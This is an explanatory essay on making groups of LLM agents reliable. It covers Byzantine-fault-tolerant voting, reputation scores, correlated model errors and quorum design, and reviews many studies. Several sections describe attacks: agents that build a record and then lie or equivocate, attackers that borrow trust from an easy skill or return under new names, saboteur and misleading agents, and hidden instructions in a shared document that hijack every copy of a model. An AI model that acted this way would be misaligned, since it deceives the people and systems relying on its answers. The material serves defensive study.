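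A wrong answer has a different effect from a crash. If three of five contract readers crash, the other two report $4.2 million and nothing contradicts them. If the three miss the amendment instead, the system receives three votes for $3.6 million, which is exactly 60%, and accepts the wrong fee. Schneider's standard tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, therefore describes separate protocols for members that stop and members that behave arbitrarily. If agents failed only by crashing, any answer that arrived would be correct, and f + 1 agents would be enough.

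A simple majority is enough here because one trusted program counts the votes. With such a counter, 2f + 1 agents can tolerate f faulty ones, even if those lie. But the counter doesn't limit the number of wrong answers to f, so Patel and colleagues assume that the models' errors are independent. If each model is wrong 5% of the time, three or more out of five will be wrong on 0.116% of tasks. For 13 models they report 3.4 errors per million, the "Six Sigma" standard in manufacturing, but the same formula gives about one per million.

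These rates are calculated, as the paper's appendix makes clear, and do not describe how the system works. The figure for 13 models assumes that all 13 vote on every task, but the system usually stops at five. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five models will be wrong on about 30 tasks per million. If their wrong answers match, the system accepts that answer without querying more models.

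Patel and colleagues do consider models that fail together. With a correlation of ρ between the models' errors, they show that the system's error rate is at most

(1 − ρ)P + ρp,

where p is the error rate of one model and P is the system's error rate if errors are independent. They estimate ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 0.05, the limit is then about 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the advertised rate. The paper says the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this appears to be an algebra mistake. Solving the same inequality for 3.4 errors per million with 13 models gives a maximum of about 0.00005.

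### When checking is easier than answering

Judging content can help only when someone in the group has the right answer and the group would otherwise choose a different one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how often this happens, which it calls the generation-verification gap. If at least one of seven readers finds the correct fee in 90 of 100 contracts, but the group selects it in only 70, the gap is 20 percentage points, and a perfect judge could close it.

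Real judges recover less, especially on difficult questions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a model can reliably check answers to hard problems only if it is good enough at solving such problems itself. Below that level, checking stops improving. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that many self-correction methods assume models are better at checking than at answering, an assumption that is fragile when the checker is imperfect. Appointing separate judges does not solve the problem of faulty members, since the judges can also be faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, has to assume an honest majority among its evaluators as well as among the agents that write the answers.

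In the contract job, the correct fee is much easier to check than the outdated one. Finding the amendment means reading up to 200 pages, but an agent that receives "$4.2 million, page 187" can confirm in one step that the amendment exists and changes the fee. A single careful reader could therefore correct six careless ones, if they open that page. An agent that receives "$3.6 million, page 12" would find that figure on the page, and only a search of the rest of the contract would show that it is out of date.

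The judges must also be free of the error they are supposed to catch. If a faulty text-splitting tool drops page 187 for all the agents that receive the claim, they will fail to find the amendment and give the correct fee a low score.

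## The case for weighting agents by their track record

Judging a claim by its content fails when all the judges have missed the same page. An agent's results on earlier contracts are another source of evidence. Suppose one of the seven readers has found the correct fee 95% of the time, and each of the other six 60%. On a new contract, the first agent reports $4.2 million and the other six report $3.6 million, which wins if each agent has one vote.

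A weighted vote gives the opposite result. If only two answers are possible and the agents err independently, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The careful agent gets a weight of 2.94, and the others get 0.41 each, or 2.43 combined. The careful agent's figure therefore wins, and it has a 63% chance of being correct if both figures were equally likely beforehand. Over many contracts, the weighted vote would be right 95% of the time and a simple majority 81%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, when the agents' accuracies are known, some set of weights does at least as well as any other way of combining their answers.

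Language-model agents can also build track records quickly. Peers in file-sharing networks rarely met twice, but a company's agents may read hundreds of contracts a week under the same names. If an agent gets 90 of 100 checked contracts right, its true accuracy is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. However, the theorem assumes these accuracies are known, and the practical difficulty is measuring them.

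### Votes with unequal weights

In *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the weights in a quorum protocol. One agent acts as leader and sends its answer to the others. Each writes its own answer and votes for the leader's unless it judges its own better. The leader's answer passes if its supporters hold more than two-thirds of the total weight, and a second round with the same threshold makes the decision final.

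In the weighted protocol that Luo and colleagues tested, an agent's weight depends on both the quality of its past answers and how trustworthy it has been. Agents start with no record, so 15 volunteers set the first weights by rating ten models on tasks such as logical reasoning and writing code. In simulations, they found that the protocol was more secure and efficient than the alternatives, and that the group's answers were better than a single model's.

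The usual proof that a quorum is safe assumes 3f + 1 agents, at most f of them faulty, and gives every agent equal weight. With unequal weights, a quorum is safe only while faulty agents hold less than a third of the total weight. Suppose one of seven agents has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.1 each. The heavy agent and any three others hold 0.7, which is enough for a quorum. If the heavy agent lies, it can vote for $3.6 million with three of its peers and for $4.2 million with the other three, and both answers will reach a quorum. With equal weights, the same group could tolerate two liars. An agent can pass the one-third limit by building a good record before it starts to lie.

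The leader also sets the weights of the agents that vote on its answer, so a hostile leader could try to favour its accomplices.

### Records that agents keep on one another

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a leader. Each agent keeps a beta score for every peer it deals with. A language model audits the peer's messages for the agent, marking each one as useful or faulty, and older marks gradually lose weight.

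An agent can also ask other agents, called witnesses, for their counts. For each witness, it divides the difference between the witness's average mark for the peer and its own by their combined uncertainty. If the result is too large, it lowers its trust in the witness and ignores the report, unless it already trusts that witness. Otherwise it adds the witness's counts to its own at a discount. Agents then steer messages away from peers with poor scores.

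Li and colleagues tested groups of five on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with some agents under instructions to mislead the rest.

| Hostile agents out of five | Accuracy with reputation | Same system without reputation | Ordinary debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

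Three hostile agents in five is well beyond the classical limit, but with that many the group did no better than a single agent, which scored 83.0% when it reasoned step by step. The auditors ran on the same model as the agents, so they could answer most of the questions themselves, which is probably how they recognised misleading answers. The result therefore also supports the case for judging content. An auditor that gets a question wrong will give a good mark to a peer that makes the same mistake.

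Even an accurate score doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents held 20 negotiations in a row. Each deal needed four votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents reported the good and bad behaviour they had seen, and code turned their counts into beta scores. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 89.5–95.4% of assessments. Yet showing agents these scores did not significantly increase the number of deals.

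Instructions on how to use the scores helped in some cases. In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, groups running Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations without scores and 68.5% with beta scores and instructions. With the same instructions but every score fixed at 0.5, they reached a deal in 49.0%, so the agents needed informative scores as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash also identified the saboteur reliably, but its groups made no significant gain in the main setting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini already reached deals about 95% of the time without scores. A program that multiplies each vote by a score avoids the problem Sarker and colleagues found, because it applies the score every time.

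### Why one score per agent can mislead

An agent that is good at one task may be poor at another. *A Few Good Clauses* found that models that were good at extracting the name from contracts often got the annual value wrong. A single score for "contract work" would hide this difference.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record for each type of work an agent does and giving more weight to outcomes that have passed a stricter check. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests, and ten security audits that only automated scanners have checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, AgentReputation would favour the second agent, while a single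 score would probably favour the first. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design, and they say that nobody yet has a good way to measure how strict a check is.

Separate records also leave less evidence for each task. Xia and Wang study a compromise, in which an agent's score for one skill borrows from its results on related skills. Let n be the number of results an agent has on a skill and o their average, from 0 to 1. The agent's estimated score on skill k is

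Σ W n o / Σ W n,

where both sums run over all the skills. The weight W is 1 for skill k itself, β for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones. Setting β to 0 keeps the skills separate, while setting every W to 1 gives a single score for the agent.

Suppose an agent has found the correct annual fee in one contract out of two, and the correct notice period in 18 out of 20. Its score on fees would be 0.50 if the two tasks were scored separately and 0.86 if they were scored together. Borrowing with β = 0.1 gives (1 + 0.1 × 18)/(2 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.70.

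Xia and Wang used simulations to find out when borrowing evidence between skills helps. They measured routing regret, the gap in ability between the best available agent and the chosen one, averaged over skills. When agents differed widely and had one result on each skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The benefit disappeared as results accumulated, because the separate scores for each skill became reliable by themselves. When agents were much alike, a single score was enough. Borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse.

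They then examined published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The 14 agents combined four ways of organising the work with older models such as GPT-4o, and all had attempted the same 168 tasks across seven apps. The best agent for phone tasks was not the best for payments or music. The table shows how well three ways of assigning the tasks to agents would have done.

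| Assignment | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best agent for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
| The best agent for each task, chosen with hindsight | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Choosing by app therefore completed about five more tasks in every hundred. This gain may be overstated, because Xia and Wang picked each app's best agent from the same results they used to measure it. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the average score rose by only 0.01. The much larger gap between the last two rows suggests that agents' strengths and weaknesses vary considerably within each app, which a record per skill cannot capture.

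### How one easy task can buy trust on a hard one

Borrowing also lets an attacker earn trust on one skill and use it on another. Xia and Wang showed this with AppWorld's note-taking and phone tasks. Agents that did well on one generally did well on the other, so borrowing between them looked reasonable. The attacker had a perfect record on note-taking but had never attempted a phone task.

Suppose the attacker has completed B notes tasks with an average score of o. It has no phone results, so only the notes results remain in the formula, and its estimated score on phone tasks is

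βBo / βB = o.

Both β and B cancel, so an attacker with a perfect score on notes gets a perfect score on phone tasks, whether it has completed one notes task or a thousand, and whether β is 0.1 or 0.001. In Xia and Wang's test, the system sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them, and routing regret rose from 0 to 0.94. They report that this happened once β reached 0.05, although the formula implies any value above zero is enough.

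The cancellation also means that making β smaller does not help, and neither does limiting how many notes results count, because one is enough. Xia and Wang also tried setting β according to how closely results on the two skills matched, but the results matched closely among the honest agents, so the attacker still benefited. A detector that flagged agents with perfect notes scores and no phone results caught every attacker, but flagging them did not stop the system from choosing them.

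Requiring direct evidence was the only defence that worked. When an agent could borrow only after attempting at least one phone task, regret fell back to 0. An attacker can meet that condition by failing a phone task, but it then needs many successes on notes tasks to make up for the failure. The table gives the estimated phone score with β = 0.1. The last column adds one good and one bad outcome to every agent's record, as the beta score does.

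| Attacker's record | Borrowing formula | With the two starting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 notes success, no phone tasks | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 24 notes successes, no phone tasks | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 64 notes successes, 1 phone failure | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 64 notes successes, 2 phone failures | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In the tests, 64 successes on notes tasks were enough to overcome one failure but not two. By the same formula, 128 would overcome two. The last column suggests a further defence that Xia and Wang did not test, which is to include the two starting outcomes. β and B then no longer cancel, so an attacker has to build up its borrowed score gradually and limits on borrowing begin to have an effect. Combining this defence with their rule would also help against an attacker that succeeds at one phone task by luck, since that attacker would otherwise score 1.00.

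### When nobody learns the right answer

AppWorld's software can check whether an agent completed a task. Xia and Wang leave out work such as summaries and translations, which no program can mark reliably. Reading fees from contracts falls between the two. A person can check a sample, and an unpaid balance may eventually reveal a mistake, but by then the agent may have read hundreds more contracts.

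Some designs avoid the wait by treating the group's decision as the right answer. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), an agent's voting weight rises when its vote matches the final decision and falls when it doesn't. *EMS* (2026) starts each agent at 0.5 and scores it by how often it agreed with the final vote on similar questions. Suppose the careful reader finds the amendment in ten contracts and the other six agents miss it every time. Under a scoring rule equivalent to the beta score, the careful reader falls to 0.08 and each of the others rises to 0.92, so the only agent that was right gets the least weight.

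Complaints are a better substitute because they come from outside the group. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language-model merchants write product listings. The merchants had instructions to be honest, but under competitive pressure 63–80% of the features they added were false. The platform never learns which features are real. It sees only the complaint rate D, which includes mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers. In each round, a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

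c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ is slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest merchant normally loses nothing. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The term λr makes the penalty heavier for trusted merchants, on the assumption that buyers check these merchants' claims less carefully and so complain less often about false ones. With Yang and colleagues' value of λ, about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero for the same excess complaints.

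Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a beta score and 91% under a flat penalty with no threshold. The rule also gave the best overall result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models tested.

A careful liar can still avoid a penalty by keeping complaints at or below the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 7.5%, 30% of misled buyers complain, and 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A merchant that misleads a tenth of its buyers gets complaints from 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5% of them, so it isn't penalized. If only 7.5% of misled buyers complained, the merchant could mislead every buyer without penalty.

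Complaints about contract fees would also be one-sided. A supplier paid $3.6 million instead of $4.2 million will complain, but one paid too much may not. An agent whose errors favour suppliers could therefore keep a clean record.

### What the name stands for

A track record is useful only if the agent that earned it is still the one answering. An agent's name refers to a combination of model, instructions, tools and memory, any of which can change. The provider may replace the model, or a developer may edit the instructions. In Li and colleagues' system, agents even rewrite their own instructions as messages arrive, but their scores stay attached to their names.

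In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each agent a certificate and a signing key. These prove which agent sent a record but, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, not that the record is true. They also don't prove that the agent still behaves as it did last week. The design includes a reputation score that gives more weight to recent results, but the experiments test only how well the system detects attacks and how quickly it records them.

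An operator could start a new record whenever an agent's model version, instructions or tools changed. But if updates were frequent, no agent would build up much of a record. Letting a new version borrow from its predecessor's record raises the same problem as borrowing between skills. Under Xia and Wang's formula, a version with no results of its own would inherit the old score in full, however much it differed from its predecessor.

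A poisoned document is harder still to handle, because it can change an agent's behaviour while the model, instructions and tools all stay the same. The record then reflects how the agent behaved before it read the document. An attacker can also have its agents behave well until they have enough influence to outvote the honest ones. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three trusted agents in a group of ten that submit the same wrong answer to a geometry problem. If each has a weight of 0.95 and the seven honest agents have 0.40 each, the wrong answer wins by 2.85 to 2.80.

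MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's weight according to how far its current answer agrees with the others, whether a small language model judges that answer correct, and whether the agent shows signs of manipulation. It also limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model. Under attack, MiniRep averaged 62.0% accuracy on competition mathematics problems, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. The alternatives included EigenTrust and the beta score, and MiniRep beat all of them in 84 of 112 attack settings. But because agreement with the others counts in an agent's favour, the only reader that finds the amendment may still lose weight.

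New names are also easy to get, since anyone can start another copy of an agent. In Xia and Wang's tests, an attacker with a bad record could return under a new name and win phone tasks again after a few notes tasks. Treating newcomers with suspicion can penalize honest ones. In the main setting of Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, honest agents' beta scores rose to 0.75–0.80, while the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. The starting score was 0.5, so an honest newcomer would have looked much like the saboteur.

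Chishti and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit, which they lose if they perform badly. This makes it expensive to join under a new name, but somebody still has to establish that the agent performed badly. A company that runs all seven contract readers doesn't need deposits, because it decides which agents join.

### Reputation as a reason to cooperate

Besides helping to filter out agents' errors, reputation can change how agents behave. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with RepuNet, a system in which agents rate one another, gossip about third parties and choose whom to deal with again. Groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini faced three situations where selfishness benefits an agent in the short term. In one, an investor entrusts money to another agent, which can then break its promise about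 how to share the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Direct experience evidently mattered more than gossip. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, so it would have given little warning of bad partners.

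The marketplace merchants responded much less to reputation alone. They kept making false claims at almost the same rate even when those claims lowered their ratings and sales. They changed only when Yang and colleagues followed each fall in reputation with a note asking the merchant to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in memory, the share of false features fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A neutral note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

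These incentives work on agents that could have behaved better and chose not to. A merchant sees only some of a product's true features, but can stay honest by listing only those. An agent reading a contract has no such option if its software dropped the page with the amendment, and lowering the agent's score does not recover the missing text.

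## Whether the agents fail together

Models trained on similar text may share habits, such as stopping at the first figure that looks like an annual fee. Like a shared faulty text-splitting tool, these habits can make several contract-reading agents wrong at once.

### What the theorem assumes

Byzantine fault tolerance allows faulty members to coordinate their lies, fail from one cause or belong to one attacker. The proof that a group needs 3f + 1 members requires only that no more than f of them are faulty. People often say that the model also assumes independent failures. He and Yu wrote in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (June 2026) that it "assumes independent node failures". A month later, in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, they correctly wrote that Byzantine members may collude and that the classical model makes no assumption of independence.

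Independence matters for justifying the assumption that no more than f members will fail. In their 1999 system, Castro and Liskov assumed that an attacker could coordinate the faulty machines, but also that machines fail independently. To make independent failure plausible, they advised running different code on each machine, with a different administrator and a different root password, so that one stolen password would not give access to every machine.

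The theorem therefore still holds when errors are correlated. If at most two of seven agents are faulty, the honest ones will agree, even if all seven run on the same model. But if they do share a model, there is much less reason to believe that at most two will be faulty.

### One shared weakness in a group of seven

Suppose each of the seven readers gets the fee wrong in 10% of contracts, and count a wrong reader as faulty, as Lee and colleagues do. The group can tolerate two. If the errors are independent, the chance that three or more readers are wrong is

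1 − 0.9⁷ − 7(0.1)(0.9⁶) − 21(0.1²)(0.9⁵) ≈ 0.026.

Now suppose half of each reader's errors come from a text-splitting tool that all seven readers share. In 5% of contracts, the tool drops the amendment and all seven are wrong. In the other 95%, each reader errs independently with a probability of about 5.3%, so each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance that three or more are wrong rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0043, or about 5.4%. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes.

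| Agents | Faulty agents tolerated | More than that are wrong, independent errors | More than that are wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 31 | 10 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Going from seven agents to 31 cuts the risk about 200-fold if their errors are independent, but hardly changes it if they share the tool, because the tool still fails on 5% of contracts. He and Yu prove a more general result. If a shared failure makes enough agents endorse the same false value to fill a quorum, a wrong decision is at least as likely as that failure, however many copies of the agent the group adds.

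The shared tool does even more damage to the final decision. A wrong fee needs five votes to pass. If the seven readers make errors independently, five or more of them are wrong in 0.02% of contracts, and they might not all report the same wrong figure. With the shared tool, five or more are wrong in 5% of contracts, and they probably all report $3.6 million.

Average error rates are also a poor guide when an attacker can choose the document. All seven agents read the same contract, including any hostile instructions hidden in it, and text that hijacks one copy of a model will probably hijack the others. He and Yu warn that a risk measured on routine tasks may not hold if an adversary selects the task after learning which models and tools the group uses.

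### How often models make the same mistake

Two wrong agents do less harm if they give different wrong answers, because each answer may then fall short of a quorum. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' wrong answers match. It used published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and compared every pair of models on the questions both got wrong.

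| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Both models gave the same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models could agree on them this often without having anything in common. Their agreement affects a vote in the same way whatever its cause.

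Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, which helps any group, but their mistakes overlapped more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

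Copies of a single model are the extreme case. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in each test. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of the tests. The answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those tests. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, it was wrong 36% of the time. Models newer than these 2025 ones answer many more such questions correctly, but seven copies of a newer model still have the same blind spots as each other.

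Using different models reduces the overlap, though by less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

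The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims, using probes of the models' internal states to read their verdicts. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Compared with written answers, the probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were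 more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so reading internal states, as Zheng and colleagues' system does, does not guarantee independent errors.

The same study describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both claims share an error. The test misses consistent errors. A contract reader that never saw the amendment would accept "the fee is below $4 million" and reject "the fee is $4 million or more", and so would every other reader that used the same tool.

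### Nine judges worth two votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters who would carry as much information as a correlated panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated it for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer.

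The correlation between two judges' errors averaged φ = 0.391. For k judges, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The formula comes from survey sampling. Averaging k independent votes divides their variance by k, while averaging correlated votes divides it only by this smaller number. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6. A panel with this average correlation can never be worth three independent votes, however many judges it has.

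The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, after allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

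Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The 100 people had also disagreed on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are minority opinions. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. When the judges compared chatbot replies, it had 1.99.

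In the 3f + 1 formula, n is the actual number of members, not the effective number of votes, because the formula counts members that might send conflicting messages. Nine members running a classical protocol in code can therefore reach agreement despite two liars, however similar their opinions are. Using the nine judges' effective number, 2.18, as n would wrongly suggest that they cannot tolerate even one liar. The effective number describes how much information their votes carry on average. In the example with the shared text-splitting tool, the errors of any two readers have a correlation of 0.47, so 31 readers are worth about two votes. They can still agree on a fee despite ten liars, but it will be the wrong fee in 5% of contracts.

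### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models can also miss the worst case, in which every model is wrong. Suppose two pools of three models each answer 100 questions, with these results:

| Questions | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | All three models | None |
| 26–50 | First model only | First and second |
| 51–75 | Second model only | First and third |
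| 76–100 | Third model only | Second and third |

In both pools, each model is wrong on 50 questions and each pair is wrong together on 25, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet all three models are wrong together on 25 questions in pool A and on none in pool B. A majority vote is wrong on 25 questions in pool A and, if the wrong answers match, on 75 in pool B.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for any pool of three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine the all-wrong rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This rate limits the accuracy of any vote, weighted or not. If it is 5%, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

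Chen measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The statistical model fitted to the average was accurate for pools of two, but it underestimated the rate by more as the pool grew.

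With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6% on this benchmark, MATH-500, whereas leading models were already scoring above 95% by early 2025. The grading program may therefore have failed to recognise correct answers to some of the 17 problems, which would inflate the measured rate. Chen had already replaced an earlier grader that marked down wordy models.

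When Chen asked 79 science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions (12.7%) that every model got wrong. With a few options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. An agent reading a fee from a contract has no list of options, so 12.7% is probably the better guide.

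### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers from two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without communicating. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in certain geometric calculations.

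Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They asked for 69 programs, using 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same geometry problem, which was to find the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points instead. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle, because the smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter. Programs in all three languages contained this mistake, and many pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

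Voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. Of these groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs.

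Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit with 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. A single program solved a problem 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote among five did so 91% of the time. Voting removed a quarter of the failures, but only achieved 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. Groups of programs from the same model achieved less than 30% of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

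These results show that voting can help even when models do not fail independently. A company that wants fewer wrong fees can gain from a vote among different models, but it cannot calculate the remaining risk by multiplying their error rates together, because that calculation assumes independent failures.

### Making room for honest mistakes

One proposed repair is to count honest mistakes separately from hostile behaviour when setting the quorum. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu add two numbers to the classical f. The first, e, is the largest number of honest agents expected to endorse the same false value. The second, u, is the largest number expected to give no usable support to a correct value, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. Each number can be exceeded, and the operator chooses how small the chance of that must be.

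A quorum of q votes in a group of n agents must then meet three conditions:

1. q > f + e, so that liars and mistaken honest agents together cannot pass a false value.
2. 2q − n > f, so that two quorums cannot accept different values.
3. q ≤ n − f − u, so that the remaining agents can still pass a correct value.

The second is the classical overlap condition. It does not include e because an honest agent votes only once, even when it is wrong. Treating mistaken agents as fully Byzantine would also be safe, but with one liar and two mistaken agents it would require ten agents, when seven can be enough.

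With seven contract readers and two possible liars, the second condition requires a quorum of at least five and the third allows at most 5 − u, so the quorum must be five and u must be zero. The first condition then limits e to two. If one honest reader misses the amendment, the liars can block the correct fee by withholding their votes. If three miss it, the liars can add their two votes and pass the wrong fee.

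He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two groups of seven that must each tolerate one liar. In the diverse group, e is 2 and u is 1, and a quorum of exactly five works. In the group of identical agents, e is 5 and u is 2. The first condition then requires all seven votes and the third allows no more than four, so no quorum works. He and Yu made up these numbers to show the method, and they report no experiments.

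Measuring e is the hard part. With the shared text-splitting tool, all seven readers are wrong in 5% of contracts. An operator who wants a risk below 5% would have to assume that every honest reader may endorse the wrong fee, in which case no quorum is large enough. Showing that a risk is small also takes many checked examples. If 500 checked contracts produced no bad quorum, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. He and Yu suggest repeating the measurements about every 30 days, and whenever a model or its tools change.

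### Choosing agents that fail differently

Another repair is to choose voters whose errors overlap less. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu apply this to agents that manage cloud computing systems. When an agent proposes a change, such as deleting old backups, a program selects a panel of other agents to review it. The selection rules cap the correlation between any two members' past errors. They also limit how many members can use the same family of models or have the same role, such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes need larger panels and lower correlations, and some roles can veto a change.

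He and Yu tested the system on 500 scenarios built from templates. The table shows how often each method approved an unsafe change in the scenarios held out for testing.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% |
| Panel of agents running the same model | 21.0% |
| Diverse panel | 0.3% |
| Same system without the diversity rules | 6.9% |
| Same system with generic roles | 14.8% |

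The 0.3% figure represents about two approvals in 600 trials. Giving the agents specific roles mattered at least as much as the diversity rules, perhaps because a database administrator and a security auditor look for different dangers. The scenarios were synthetic, though, and He and Yu labelled them themselves.

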